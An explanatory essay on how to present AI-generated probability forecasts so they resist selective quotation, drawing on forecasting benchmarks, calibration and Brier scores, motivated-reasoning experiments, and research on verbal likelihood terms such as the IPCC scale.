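# Presenting AI forecasts so that they are hard to cherry-pick

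## AI forecasts and how true quotations can mislead

An AI forecast is a probability that an AI system states for a future event, such as a 7% chance that Americans will catch colds half as often by 2040. The best of these systems now forecast about as accurately as skilled human forecasters, and researchers have begun to publish AI forecasts next to the judgments of human experts. But readers can still misread an accurate forecast. Most forecasts on serious questions have several parts, and readers seldom take in all of them. A person who hopes for a particular answer can often find a part that seems to give it. The problem is therefore to find the words, numbers or charts that leave the least room for selective reading. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with human readers, and some comes from research on training and testing language models.

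### What an AI forecast contains

Nobody can check a forecast unless its question has a date and a rule for settling it. One question in a spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from people and AI systems, was whether OpenAI would file its initial registration for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026. The question has a specific event, a deadline and a public record that settles it.

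Metaculus gave each of its own bots (AI systems that forecast without human help) a question, some background, the exact criteria for settling the question, a summary of recent news and the day's date. It instructed the bot to write down how much time remained, what would happen if nothing changed, one course of events that would lead to No and one that would lead to Yes, and to end with a probability between 0 and 100%. The complete output therefore has a question, a number and reasons, including a scenario for each answer.

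The forecast about colds is real. The writer Scott Alexander obtained it from the company FutureSearch and described it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The question was whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040, now that some Silicon Valley donors have started a project to end them. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It put the chance at 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds, people probably would not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and there is no routine national count of colds. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording.

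Even this simple forecast is easy to misquote. Someone might subtract the 7% from 100% and wrongly report a 93% chance that colds stay as common as they are. The question would also resolve as No if colds fell by 40%, and it might resolve as No if they halved but nobody could measure the drop.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a system gives 70% to each of 100 different events and only 50 happen, it was overconfident. A single event is almost no evidence about calibration, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% events fail to happen about 30% of the time.

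Researchers measure calibration by grouping many forecasts by stated probability and comparing that probability with how often the events happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did this for three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that events a model put at about 50% typically happened less than half the time. Newer models seem to do better. Cassi, which has one of the leading forecasting systems, told Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds that it no longer saw a need to correct its forecasts for calibration because current models were already broadly well calibrated (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*).

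Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also takes account of how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

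The score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% worsens the expected score to 0.25. Because squared probabilities are hard to interpret, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A forecaster with perfect foresight gets 100%, and one who always says 50% gets 50%.

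### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Most of the evidence comes from two continuing comparisons. One is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) took some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and generated others, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, by applying templates to public data. In that first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

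By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave that autumn's scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

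The main weakness of this comparison is that humans and machines answered different questions. The superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, and none of those questions were put to the latest models, as Bastani and colleagues noted. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and revised little, whereas they normally discuss their forecasts and update them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection seems fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

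The other comparison avoids this problem because Metaculus puts the same questions to its professional forecasters and to bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where zero means the teams did equally well. The p-value was 0.935, so the result gives no real evidence that the professionals were better. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Two quite different tests now point to rough parity between the best AI systems and skilled humans, although failing to detect a difference does not prove that they are equal.

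The argument over ForecastBench also shows how one set of results can support very different headlines. On questions from prediction markets, the prompt includes a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price. "AI has matched the superforecasters" and "most AI forecasters do worse than a copier" are both defensible summaries of the same leaderboard. Dominus objected only to "how the number travels downstream," not to the institute's claim.

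### Three true quotations from one forecast

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a city council may adopt a rent cap, a legal limit on how much landlords can charge. An AI system forecasts whether the council will adopt the cap before July 1, 2027, and whether home building will fall, meaning that the city issues permits for fewer new homes in 2028 than in 2026. City records will settle both questions.

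| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The council adopts the rent cap | 40% |
| Home building falls, if the council adopts the cap | 55% |
| Home building falls, if the council does not adopt it | 40% |
| Home building falls, overall | 46% |

The overall figure of 46% is the average of 55% and 40%, weighted by the chance of each course (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.46). Suppose three groups quote the forecast.

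- A landlords' association writes: "AI forecast: home building will probably fall if the city caps rents." Readers are likely to conclude that the cap would cause a slump.
- A tenants' union writes: "AI forecast: 40% chance that home building falls even without a rent cap." Readers are likely to conclude that building is in trouble anyway and the cap hardly matters.
- The mayor's office writes: "AI forecast: home building more likely than not to hold up." Readers are likely to conclude that there is little to worry about, whichever way the council votes.

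A fact-checker with the full forecast would pass all three. Yet someone deciding whether to support the cap would want to know that the chance of a fall is 15 percentage points higher with it than without it, and none of the quotations contains that comparison. (Whether the cap would *cause* the difference is a further question, which belongs with conditional forecasts.)

Better calibration would not help. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives this same forecast for 1,000 cities. About 400 adopt a cap, and building falls in 220 of them. About 600 do not, and building falls in 240 of those. Building therefore falls in 460 cities in all, so every number in the table is right, and each group can cite the record in its defence. The landlords' association could quote only the with-cap figure in every city, and an audit would find its quoted figures perfectly calibrated, since 220 out of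 400 is 55%. The Brier score would not reveal the problem either, because it compares the stated probability with the outcome and does not measure what the reader believes.

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, compares AI and expert forecasts on several sharply partisan questions. Both sets of forecasts rated it somewhat likely that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a prominent opposition figure in 2027–2028. Both also rated charges likely if the department announced an investigation, but a conviction unlikely. One camp could truthfully report that forecasters expect charges, without mentioning that this assumes an announced investigation, and the other could truthfully report that forecasters do not expect a conviction.

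### When using only a part is reasonable

Cherry-picking here means using a true part of a forecast in a way that gives a false impression of the whole. It can be unintentional, and not every partial quotation is cherry-picking. A builder deciding whether to buy land after the council has adopted the cap needs the 55% and can ignore the rest. A bank that must set its lending plan before the vote can reasonably use the 46%. A council member still deciding how to vote needs both the 55% and the 40%.

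A forecast is often useful only if people can focus on its parts. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome on its own, and that they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. A rule that people must always repeat the entire forecast would keep them from focusing on the parts they need, and few would follow it.

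A workable test is whether adding the missing parts would change the reader's answer to their own question. The builder's answer would stay the same, but a voter who saw only the landlords' headline might well reconsider on learning that the chance of a fall is 40% without the cap. By this test, the same sentence can be fair in a memo to builders and misleading on a campaign leaflet, because the two audiences are asking different questions. Whoever designs a format cannot know who will read the forecast, so the most they can do is keep together the parts that are likely to mislead when separated.

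### Where selection happens

Selection can happen when people ask for a forecast, read it, remember it or retell it.

Cherry-picking can begin before any forecast exists, with the choice of what to ask. If the landlords' association asks only what will happen if the cap passes, it gets 55% and has no other forecast to leave out. It can also ask again with a different wording or threshold, or try another system. This is cheap. Alexander paid $8, and the system's answer ended with a suggestion of a softer target to ask about next. Repeated questions may also produce contradictory probabilities, which gives the asker more to choose from. Publishing a fixed list of questions limits this. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the answers of three AI forecasters with their differing dates, and keeps settled and cancelled questions on view so that the record stays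 complete.

Readers take in only part of a forecast even when all of it is on the page. A supporter of the cap may treat 55% as little better than a coin toss, while an opponent treats it as a warning. Readers can also choose between the written reasons, since a bot that follows the Metaculus instructions gives one scenario that leads to Yes and another that leads to No.

Even someone who read the rent-cap forecast carefully might remember a month later only that "the AI expected building to fall", forgetting both the number and the condition. They may then repeat the claim in good faith.

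People who repeat part of a forecast pass it on to others who never saw the rest. Even specialists argue over such partial accounts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of a survey of forecasters gave a very different impression from the full report. A well-designed chart may help people who look at it, but those who hear only a headline will get the missing context only if it is in the sentence that people repeat.

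## How readers' wishes shape what they take in and remember

A landlord who opposes the rent cap and a tenant who supports it can both read the whole forecast carefully and still end up believing different things. People are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. Motivated reading is this tendency applied to a forecast. It has limits, which a good format can exploit.

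### Wanted conclusions need a justification

Much later research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which argues that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find enough support. Bias enters as they search for that support. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember more of their past successes than their failures, without noticing that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different conclusion. People often accept conclusions they dislike when the evidence for those conclusions is strong.

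If this is right, a format matters because of how much material it gives readers to build a case for what they want to believe. A tenant who wants the cap can hardly read a 55% chance that construction will fall with the cap in place as 5%. But they can plausibly call it a coin toss, focus on the more hopeful scenario, or say that permits are only a rough guide to how many homes get built. Vague likelihood words and wide ranges give readers even more room for interpretation.

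Readers can use uncertainty to justify being more hopeful than a forecast. *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis in Patients* analysed the comments of families who were more hopeful than the physician about a relative with a severe brain injury (94 patients). Many families cited faith, whether in God or in the patient's strength. Families also cited the uncertainty of the prognosis, and some felt that the physician was being cautious because of it. A better format could do little about faith, but it might make uncertainty harder to use as a justification by stating how uncertain the outcome is instead of only that it is uncertain.

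Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who mainly wanted to be accurate, often because they expected to have to justify their judgments to others. They reasoned more carefully and showed less of several common biases. Telling people they would have to justify their judgments helped only if they knew before they saw the evidence, which suggests that a warning printed underneath a forecast may come too late. Extra care can also make judgments worse. In one experiment, irrelevant details had more influence on people who expected to justify their predictions about a person than on other participants. A forecast with pages of reasons contains many such details that could sway a conscientious reader.

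### Understanding a number without believing it

An experiment suggests that making a number as clear as possible does not always stop readers from interpreting it as they wish. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, asked 399 American women to imagine going into labour at 22 weeks of pregnancy. Each woman saw an icon array, a chart of 100 small figures that shows how many out of 100 people have a given outcome. Some women's charts showed 15 of 100 babies surviving with intensive care, and the others' showed 45.

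The researchers suspected that parents could think such a chart didn't apply to their own baby, since it describes 100 other babies. As soon as the chart appeared, they asked half the women to state their own baby's percentage chance of survival. The other half only reported how many babies out of 100 would survive. All the women then used a slider to show what they believed "at a gut level" their own baby's chances were. The slider had no numbers, only the labels "No chance of survival" and "Definitely will survive" at its ends.

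Of the women asked about their own baby, 92% gave the correct percentage, but that percentage made no significant difference to their optimism. Among the women who had only counted survivors, the average slider setting was 41% for those shown a survival rate of 15 in 100 and 56% for those shown 45 in 100.

Strueder and colleagues also asked the women to mark, on a slider without numbers, the chance of drawing a blue marble from a jar in which 15 or 45 of 100 marbles were blue. The women placed this chance significantly lower than the baby's chance of survival, so a general tendency to place such chances too far along the slider does not explain the result. The women's gut beliefs were also associated with their choices. Of those with above-median optimism, 91% chose intensive care over comfort care, compared with 41% of the rest. The survival rate on the chart had no significant effect on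 the choice. It is less clear that optimism caused the choice, because the women already knew that they would have to choose, and some may have decided before they used the slider.

Nearly half of the women said that they would be more optimistic than the doctor's numbers suggested, so many were aware of the difference. Some may have been expressing hope as much as belief. The situation was also imaginary, and few forecasts concern anything as important as a child's life, so the effect may well be smaller for forecasts about more ordinary subjects, such as building permits. Still, the women would have scored almost perfectly on a quiz about what the chart showed, and their answers would not have revealed their optimism.

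### Does skill with numbers help?

One might hope that people who are good with numbers would be harder to mislead, including by themselves. Dan Kahan and three colleagues reported something close to the opposite. They gave 1,111 people a small table of invented results, described either as a trial of a skin cream or as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. A later experiment used this version, about Muslim prayer rooms in German towns:

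| | Support for extremism rose | Support for extremism fell |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that relaxed their rules on prayer rooms | 181 | 61 |
| Towns that kept their rules | 87 | 17 |

The correct way to read the invented data is to compare proportions. Support rose in 75% of the towns that relaxed their rules and in 84% of those that did not, so the data favour relaxed rules. Readers who look only at the largest number, 181, may wrongly conclude that relaxed rules go with rising extremism.

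According to *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), Kahan's team found that the people best with numbers were the most likely to be right about the skin cream, but did better than others on handguns only when the right answer suited their politics. The team called this motivated numeracy. The idea is that skilled people do the harder calculation when they dislike the easy answer and stop at the easy answer when they like it. If so, adding detail to a forecast could help the most capable partisans mislead themselves.

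The finding has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman did not reproduce it, although they analysed only 55 students, too few for the failure to mean much. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in Britain with about 1,000 people each. Participants did better when the right answer matched their ideology, but those good with numbers showed no sign of being more biased than the rest. The main analyses covered only the 320 or so people in each experiment with the most extreme ideological scores, so a small effect could have been missed. The paper also cites two other failed replications and one study with contrary evidence. On balance, skill with numbers seems to help people get the right answer without making them immune to bias, and it probably does not make the bias worse. In the first British experiment, highly numerate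 people were right 89% of the time about the skin cream and 68% about prayer rooms.

Gustafsson and colleagues got their more useful result for designing formats by showing people the same table a second time. In the first experiment, they added a paragraph that worked through the calculation and gave the percentages, but the bias fell only slightly. In the second, they put the percentages in the table, beside the raw numbers.

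| Participants' score for right-wing authoritarianism | Gap in accuracy, plain table | Gap in accuracy, percentages in the table |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33 points | 2 points |
| Low | 19 points | 13 points |

The gap here is the difference between how often people with similar views answered correctly when the right answer matched their ideology and how often they did when it did not. (Right-wing authoritarianism is a psychological scale of attitudes to authority and tradition.) The paragraph and the table gave the same percentages, so where a number appears may matter as much as whether it appears at all. Nobody saw the plain table twice, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It probably does not explain most of it, since people in the first experiment also had a second try and stayed nearly as biased as before.

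Ballarini and Sloman tried another remedy. Before answering, some of their students had to choose between rival interpretations of the data, one of which used the correct method. Among students good with numbers, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome right answers fell from 25 percentage points to 3, and overall accuracy rose from 43% to 68%. Among the others, the gap also fell, from 26 points to 11, but overall accuracy dropped from 28% to 13%. When nearly everyone is wrong, the gap can't be large, even if people are biased. A format that brings opposing readers closer together is therefore an improvement only if they also understand the forecast at least as well as before.

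### Wishes and prior beliefs

Two people can read the same forecast and still disagree without any wishful thinking. Suppose a landlord thinks there is an 80% chance that construction will fall if the council adopts the cap, and a tenant thinks there is a 30% chance. Both read the AI's forecast of 55% and give it the same weight as their own opinion. The landlord ends up at 67.5% and the tenant at 42.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 25 but doesn't close.

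The most natural measure of motivated reading is the reader gap, the difference in average belief between readers who want opposite answers and have read the same forecast. The gap shows the effect of wishes only if the two groups began with similar beliefs or if researchers adjust for the difference. In politics, the groups seldom begin that way. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people usually already believe what they want to be true, so many experiments cannot separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs. Gustafsson and colleagues concede that their own design has this problem. They add, fairly, that they asked what the numbers in the table showed, which readers should get right whatever they already believed about prayer rooms.

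One solution is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and some not. Both beliefs and wishes affected the judgments. But people may have come to believe that a policy works because they support it, in which case measuring the two separately does not fully separate them.

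Another solution is to change what people have at stake. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020) let people in a laboratory choose what kind of feedback they would get. For some, the feedback concerned their rank on an intelligence test. For others, it concerned a random number, which gave them no reason for pride. People whose intelligence was at stake chose kinds of feedback in which bad news stood out less. When they then received bad news in this form, they changed their beliefs less, which did not happen with the random number. If an AI system offers users several displays of a forecast, they might likewise pick the one that is easiest to misread.

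Prior beliefs also seem to affect how people use advice from algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report a Dutch experiment in which 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a group. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The 1,345 civil servants in a further experiment did not show this selective use of advice. The researchers suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm. A stereotype is a belief more than a wish, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of readers' wishes. They do give some reason to doubt that people will read a forecast more even-handedly just because a machine produced it.

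### Good news and bad news

Many psychologists have argued that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. In a common experiment, people estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn the average risk and then estimate their own again. People who overestimated their risk at first seem to correct their estimates more than people who underestimated it.

Critics reply that the design of these experiments can produce this pattern by itself, as Hutmacher and colleagues report in their review of the dispute. For example, suppose a non-smoker thinks that the average risk of a disease is 20% and that her own is 10% because she does not smoke. She then learns that the average is 15%. The researcher records this as bad news because 15% is higher than her 10%. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate to about 7.5%. In the data,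 she seems to be refusing to accept bad news. If many people think their own risk is below average, such cases will be common, and a group of sensible people will seem biased.

Defenders of the original finding have published a rebuttal, and the dispute is not settled. Castagnetti and Schmacker's result seems less exposed to the objection because they compared reactions to feedback about intelligence with reactions to feedback about a random number. Some researchers also argue that wishes affect how people choose and judge evidence, but not the final step of changing a belief. That would be encouraging for designers, because a format can influence how people read a forecast but has little influence on what they do with it afterwards.

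### What readers remember

A reader can also accept an unwelcome forecast at first but forget it later. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on how they had done in an intelligence test and measured its effect on their beliefs right away and a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect, while the effect of bad feedback faded. People also recalled good feedback better than bad, which suggests that forgetting was part of the explanation. When Zimmermann gave them an incentive to hold accurate beliefs, the bias shrank.

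In a large experiment reported in *Motivated False Memory*, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) found that people tended to forget negative events and also had false memories, which favoured positive events. For a forecast, a false memory is worse than forgetting, because a landlord who has forgotten the AI's figure may look it up, but one who clearly but wrongly remembers it as 75% has no reason to.

New information can also affect what comes to mind. In *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, Maier and Quint (2025) propose a model in which people more easily recall information that is pleasant or that resembles what is in front of them. These two tendencies can strengthen or offset each other, and in the model they are more likely to strengthen each other when people put little effort into remembering. A tenant skimming a cheerful headline about new homes might think of earlier cheerful headlines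 and forget the forecast of a likely fall.

These results probably overstate the problem for most forecasts. Zimmermann's participants were remembering how intelligent they had turned out to be, which most people care about more than a city's building permits. Hutmacher and colleagues report that an older meta-analysis, covering a wider range of topics, found that people do remember welcome information better, but the average effect was small and varied a great deal between studies. People also sometimes have good reason to remember what they dislike. A campaigner for the rent cap may know the 55% by heart after spending weeks preparing an answer to it.

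## Likelihood words and the IPCC scale

Most people who repeat a forecast describe it in words rather than numbers. A newspaper might report the 55% chance that home building falls under the rent cap as "could well fall", and a reader who dislikes that conclusion can then interpret "could well" however they like. Psychologists call such phrases verbal probabilities. Several organisations have defined them numerically, but readers often ignore the definitions.

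In 1951, Sherman Kent and his colleagues who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. He later proposed a scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. NATO and the US intelligence agencies now have their own scales, but much of the research concerns the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

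### The panel's two scales

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

Some of these bands overlap. A writer who thinks an event has a 95% chance can truthfully call it either "likely" or "very likely", and so can choose the weaker or the stronger term while still following the rules.

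The scale's middle band, "about as likely as not", runs from 33% to 66% and covers every probability in the rent-cap forecast. On this scale, a fall in home building is "about as likely as not" with the cap, without it and overall. This hides the 15-point difference that matters to a voter, and the tenants' union could truthfully report that the forecast for building is the same with or without the cap.

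The panel has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high. Authors use it to rate how much evidence supports a finding and how much experts agree about it. Two forecasts can have the same likelihood but different levels of confidence. A forecaster can give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a new kind of rent cap reducing building, but have high confidence in the first estimate and little in the second, because few cities have tried such a cap. For some findings, the evidence is too thin or mixed to support any probability, but authors can still say how good the evidence is.

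The drawback is that readers can confuse the two scales or pick the one that suits them. Someone who wants to dismiss a finding can quote "low confidence" and leave out the probability. *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that the panel's own authors applied the system inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions within it remain unclear. Government delegates also use the wording as a diplomatic tool when they meet to adopt the reports.

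The panel kept its 2010 guidance on these terms for its sixth assessment. It is unclear whether the seventh will change that guidance. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the volume on physical science between August and October 2026, so the wording will not be final for some time.

### How readers understand the terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people at the University of Illinois sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words. Others could open the panel's table of meanings at any time. The rest saw the verbal-numerical format, which put a numerical range beside the term in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

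| Term | Panel's meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the sentence, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. About 64% of participants put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, and 50% still did with the ranges. The table of meanings helped only slightly, although it was one click away. Putting the range in the sentence itself reduced the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. As in the British experiment on prayer rooms, numbers helped most when they were placed where people were looking.

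Some of the confusion came from the test sentences. The researchers had rewritten a few sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, which produced confusing statements such as that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. In *Never Say “Not”*, a reanalysis of the data, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) found that negative wording made people's readings worse. The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" therefore probably exaggerate how badly people understand these terms in ordinary sentences.

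In that first experiment, participants' attitudes to climate change had no consistent relation to how they read the terms. But when the team surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2012, readings did vary with people's ideology and their views on climate change. This could happen even without wishful thinking, because someone who doubts that the climate is changing may find it hard to believe that any scientist would put the chance above 90%. The verbal-numerical format improved understanding whatever people's views were, but if both sides improve by the same amount, the gap between them will not narrow.

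A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries. In all 25 samples, which covered 17 languages, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2016). The vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

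One group in this study was given the panel's table of meanings, and the other saw numbers in brackets beside the terms. The numbers raised the share of answers inside the panel's band from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". Gains were smaller for the milder terms, from 38% to 48% for "likely" and from 37% to 43% for "unlikely". Even with the correct range in the same sentence, more than half the answers for every term fell outside it. Some participants may have given their own view of the climate claim instead of the authors' view, and others may have ignored the brackets.

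The format also made readings more similar across languages. This matters because an AI system may give the same forecast to people all over the world. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed from the panel's definitions considerably more than British readers did, and varied more among themselves.

### Moving the bands or dropping the words

Another approach is to change the definitions to match what people already think the words mean. Budescu and colleagues used Americans' everyday interpretations to draw new bands, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian participants. Most answers still fell outside the new bands, but about 40% fell inside, compared with 26% for the panel's bands. Part of this gain probably comes from widening the panel's narrow bands for the extreme terms, since more answers will fall inside a wider band even if nobody understands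 the term any better.

Numbers in brackets have also helped with other scales. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence scale on 924 people, and readers understood the terms best when the range appeared in the sentence. On that scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but "unlikely" to a climate scientist, and a reader who doesn't know which scale a writer is using can't tell what range the term stands for.

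The word may be unnecessary if readers get the likelihood from the number. In an online experiment, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in an invented humanitarian crisis. The forecast used "likely" or "unlikely", the matching range from NATO's scale, or both. On that scale, "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. Three quarters of the participants had seen the scale's numerical definitions just before reading the forecast. The others, who made up about half of the group given only a word, had seen NATO's terms without the numbers. The table covers the 902 people who had seen the definitions.

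| Form of the forecast | Best estimates inside NATO's band | Answers within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, both close to 50%. Some of those who answered 50% may have meant they didn't know. Even without them, readings of the words were closer to 50% than readings of the numbers.

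Adding the word to the range did not help people understand it, and words may even make understanding worse. People who read about the risks of a cancer treatment overestimated them far more when phrases such as "common" accompanied the numbers than when the numbers stood alone. The best remaining argument for the verbal-numerical format is that journalists will probably turn a bare number into a word anyway, and a forecast that already includes a suitable word may discourage them from picking a more dramatic one. These experiments can't settle that argument because they tested what people understood, not what they repeated.

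If a forecast includes a likelihood word, the number beside it should be the forecast itself, not the definition of the word. The 7% chance that colds halve by 2040 should appear as "very unlikely (7%)" rather than "very unlikely (less than 10%)", which leaves out information and may make readers think that the system could not narrow the chance down further. The Illinois participants did respond to more precise numbers. When the range beside "likely" was 10 points wide instead of running from 66% upwards, the span of probabilities they considered possible shrank from 32 points to 19.

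### Stretching a word to fit a wish

Most of these experiments measured misunderstanding among people with no stake in the answer. In *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, Piercey (2009) used an accounting task to study people who preferred one conclusion. Accountants often judge how likely a loss is, and their employers or clients may hope to hear that it is not very likely. Piercey predicted that people would give optimistic assessments more readily in words than in numbers, because they could redefine the words later. Someone who had called a loss "somewhat possible" could say after it happened that the phrase had always covered quite serious risks.

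The experiment supported this prediction. Assessments in words were more biased than assessments in numbers, yet people considered them easier to justify. This fits Kunda's argument, since a phrase with several meanings is easier to defend than a number. But Piercey tested people making their own assessments, not people reading someone else's. Readers probably stretch words in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't show how far.

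People also choose words over numbers more often when they want to influence others. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) told 500 participants the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Each participant sent a message to a partner, who had to guess that chance. Sometimes the sender earned more if the guess was accurate, and sometimes if it was high or low. Senders who wanted an accurate guess chose words over numbers only 14% of the time. An incentive to push the guess up or down raised this by 25 percentage points.

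When senders with such an incentive had to give a number, about three quarters stayed within 3 points of the truth or erred against their own interest. Senders who preferred words slanted their words considerably more than their numbers. Thaler and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of outright lying. A sender who knows the chance is 57% may be unwilling to write "66%" but happy to write "probable", which has much the same effect on the partner and is arguably true. Senders apparently turned to numerical ranges for the same reason. Senders who were good with numbers were more likely than others to switch to words when they had something to gain.

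The slanted messages shifted partners' guesses, which were 23 points higher on average when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Even partners who knew about the sender's incentive did not correct for it enough. A second experiment, in which academics described research findings to government policymakers, gave similar results. An AI system that publishes only numbers therefore removes one source of vagueness, but a landlords' association can easily reintroduce it by describing a 55% chance of a fall in construction as "probable".

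### Words that point in one direction

Two phrases can convey the same probability but leave different impressions. "It is unlikely that the river will flood" makes people think of reasons why it won't, while "There is a small possibility that the river will flood" makes them think of reasons why it might. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs in eight experiments with 4,150 people. The following results come from one experiment with 481 British participants.

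| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that people took the phrase to mean | 24% | 19% |
| People who completed a flood forecast with a reason against flooding | 97% | 20% |
| People who thought a scientist using the phrase disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| People who applied the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

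Participants took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", but when explaining "unlikely", nearly all of them gave a reason why the flood would not happen. The last two rows suggest why the word makes scientists seem to disagree. People often say "unlikely" to contradict an extreme claim, so readers who see it in a forecast may imagine that it comes from a dispute.

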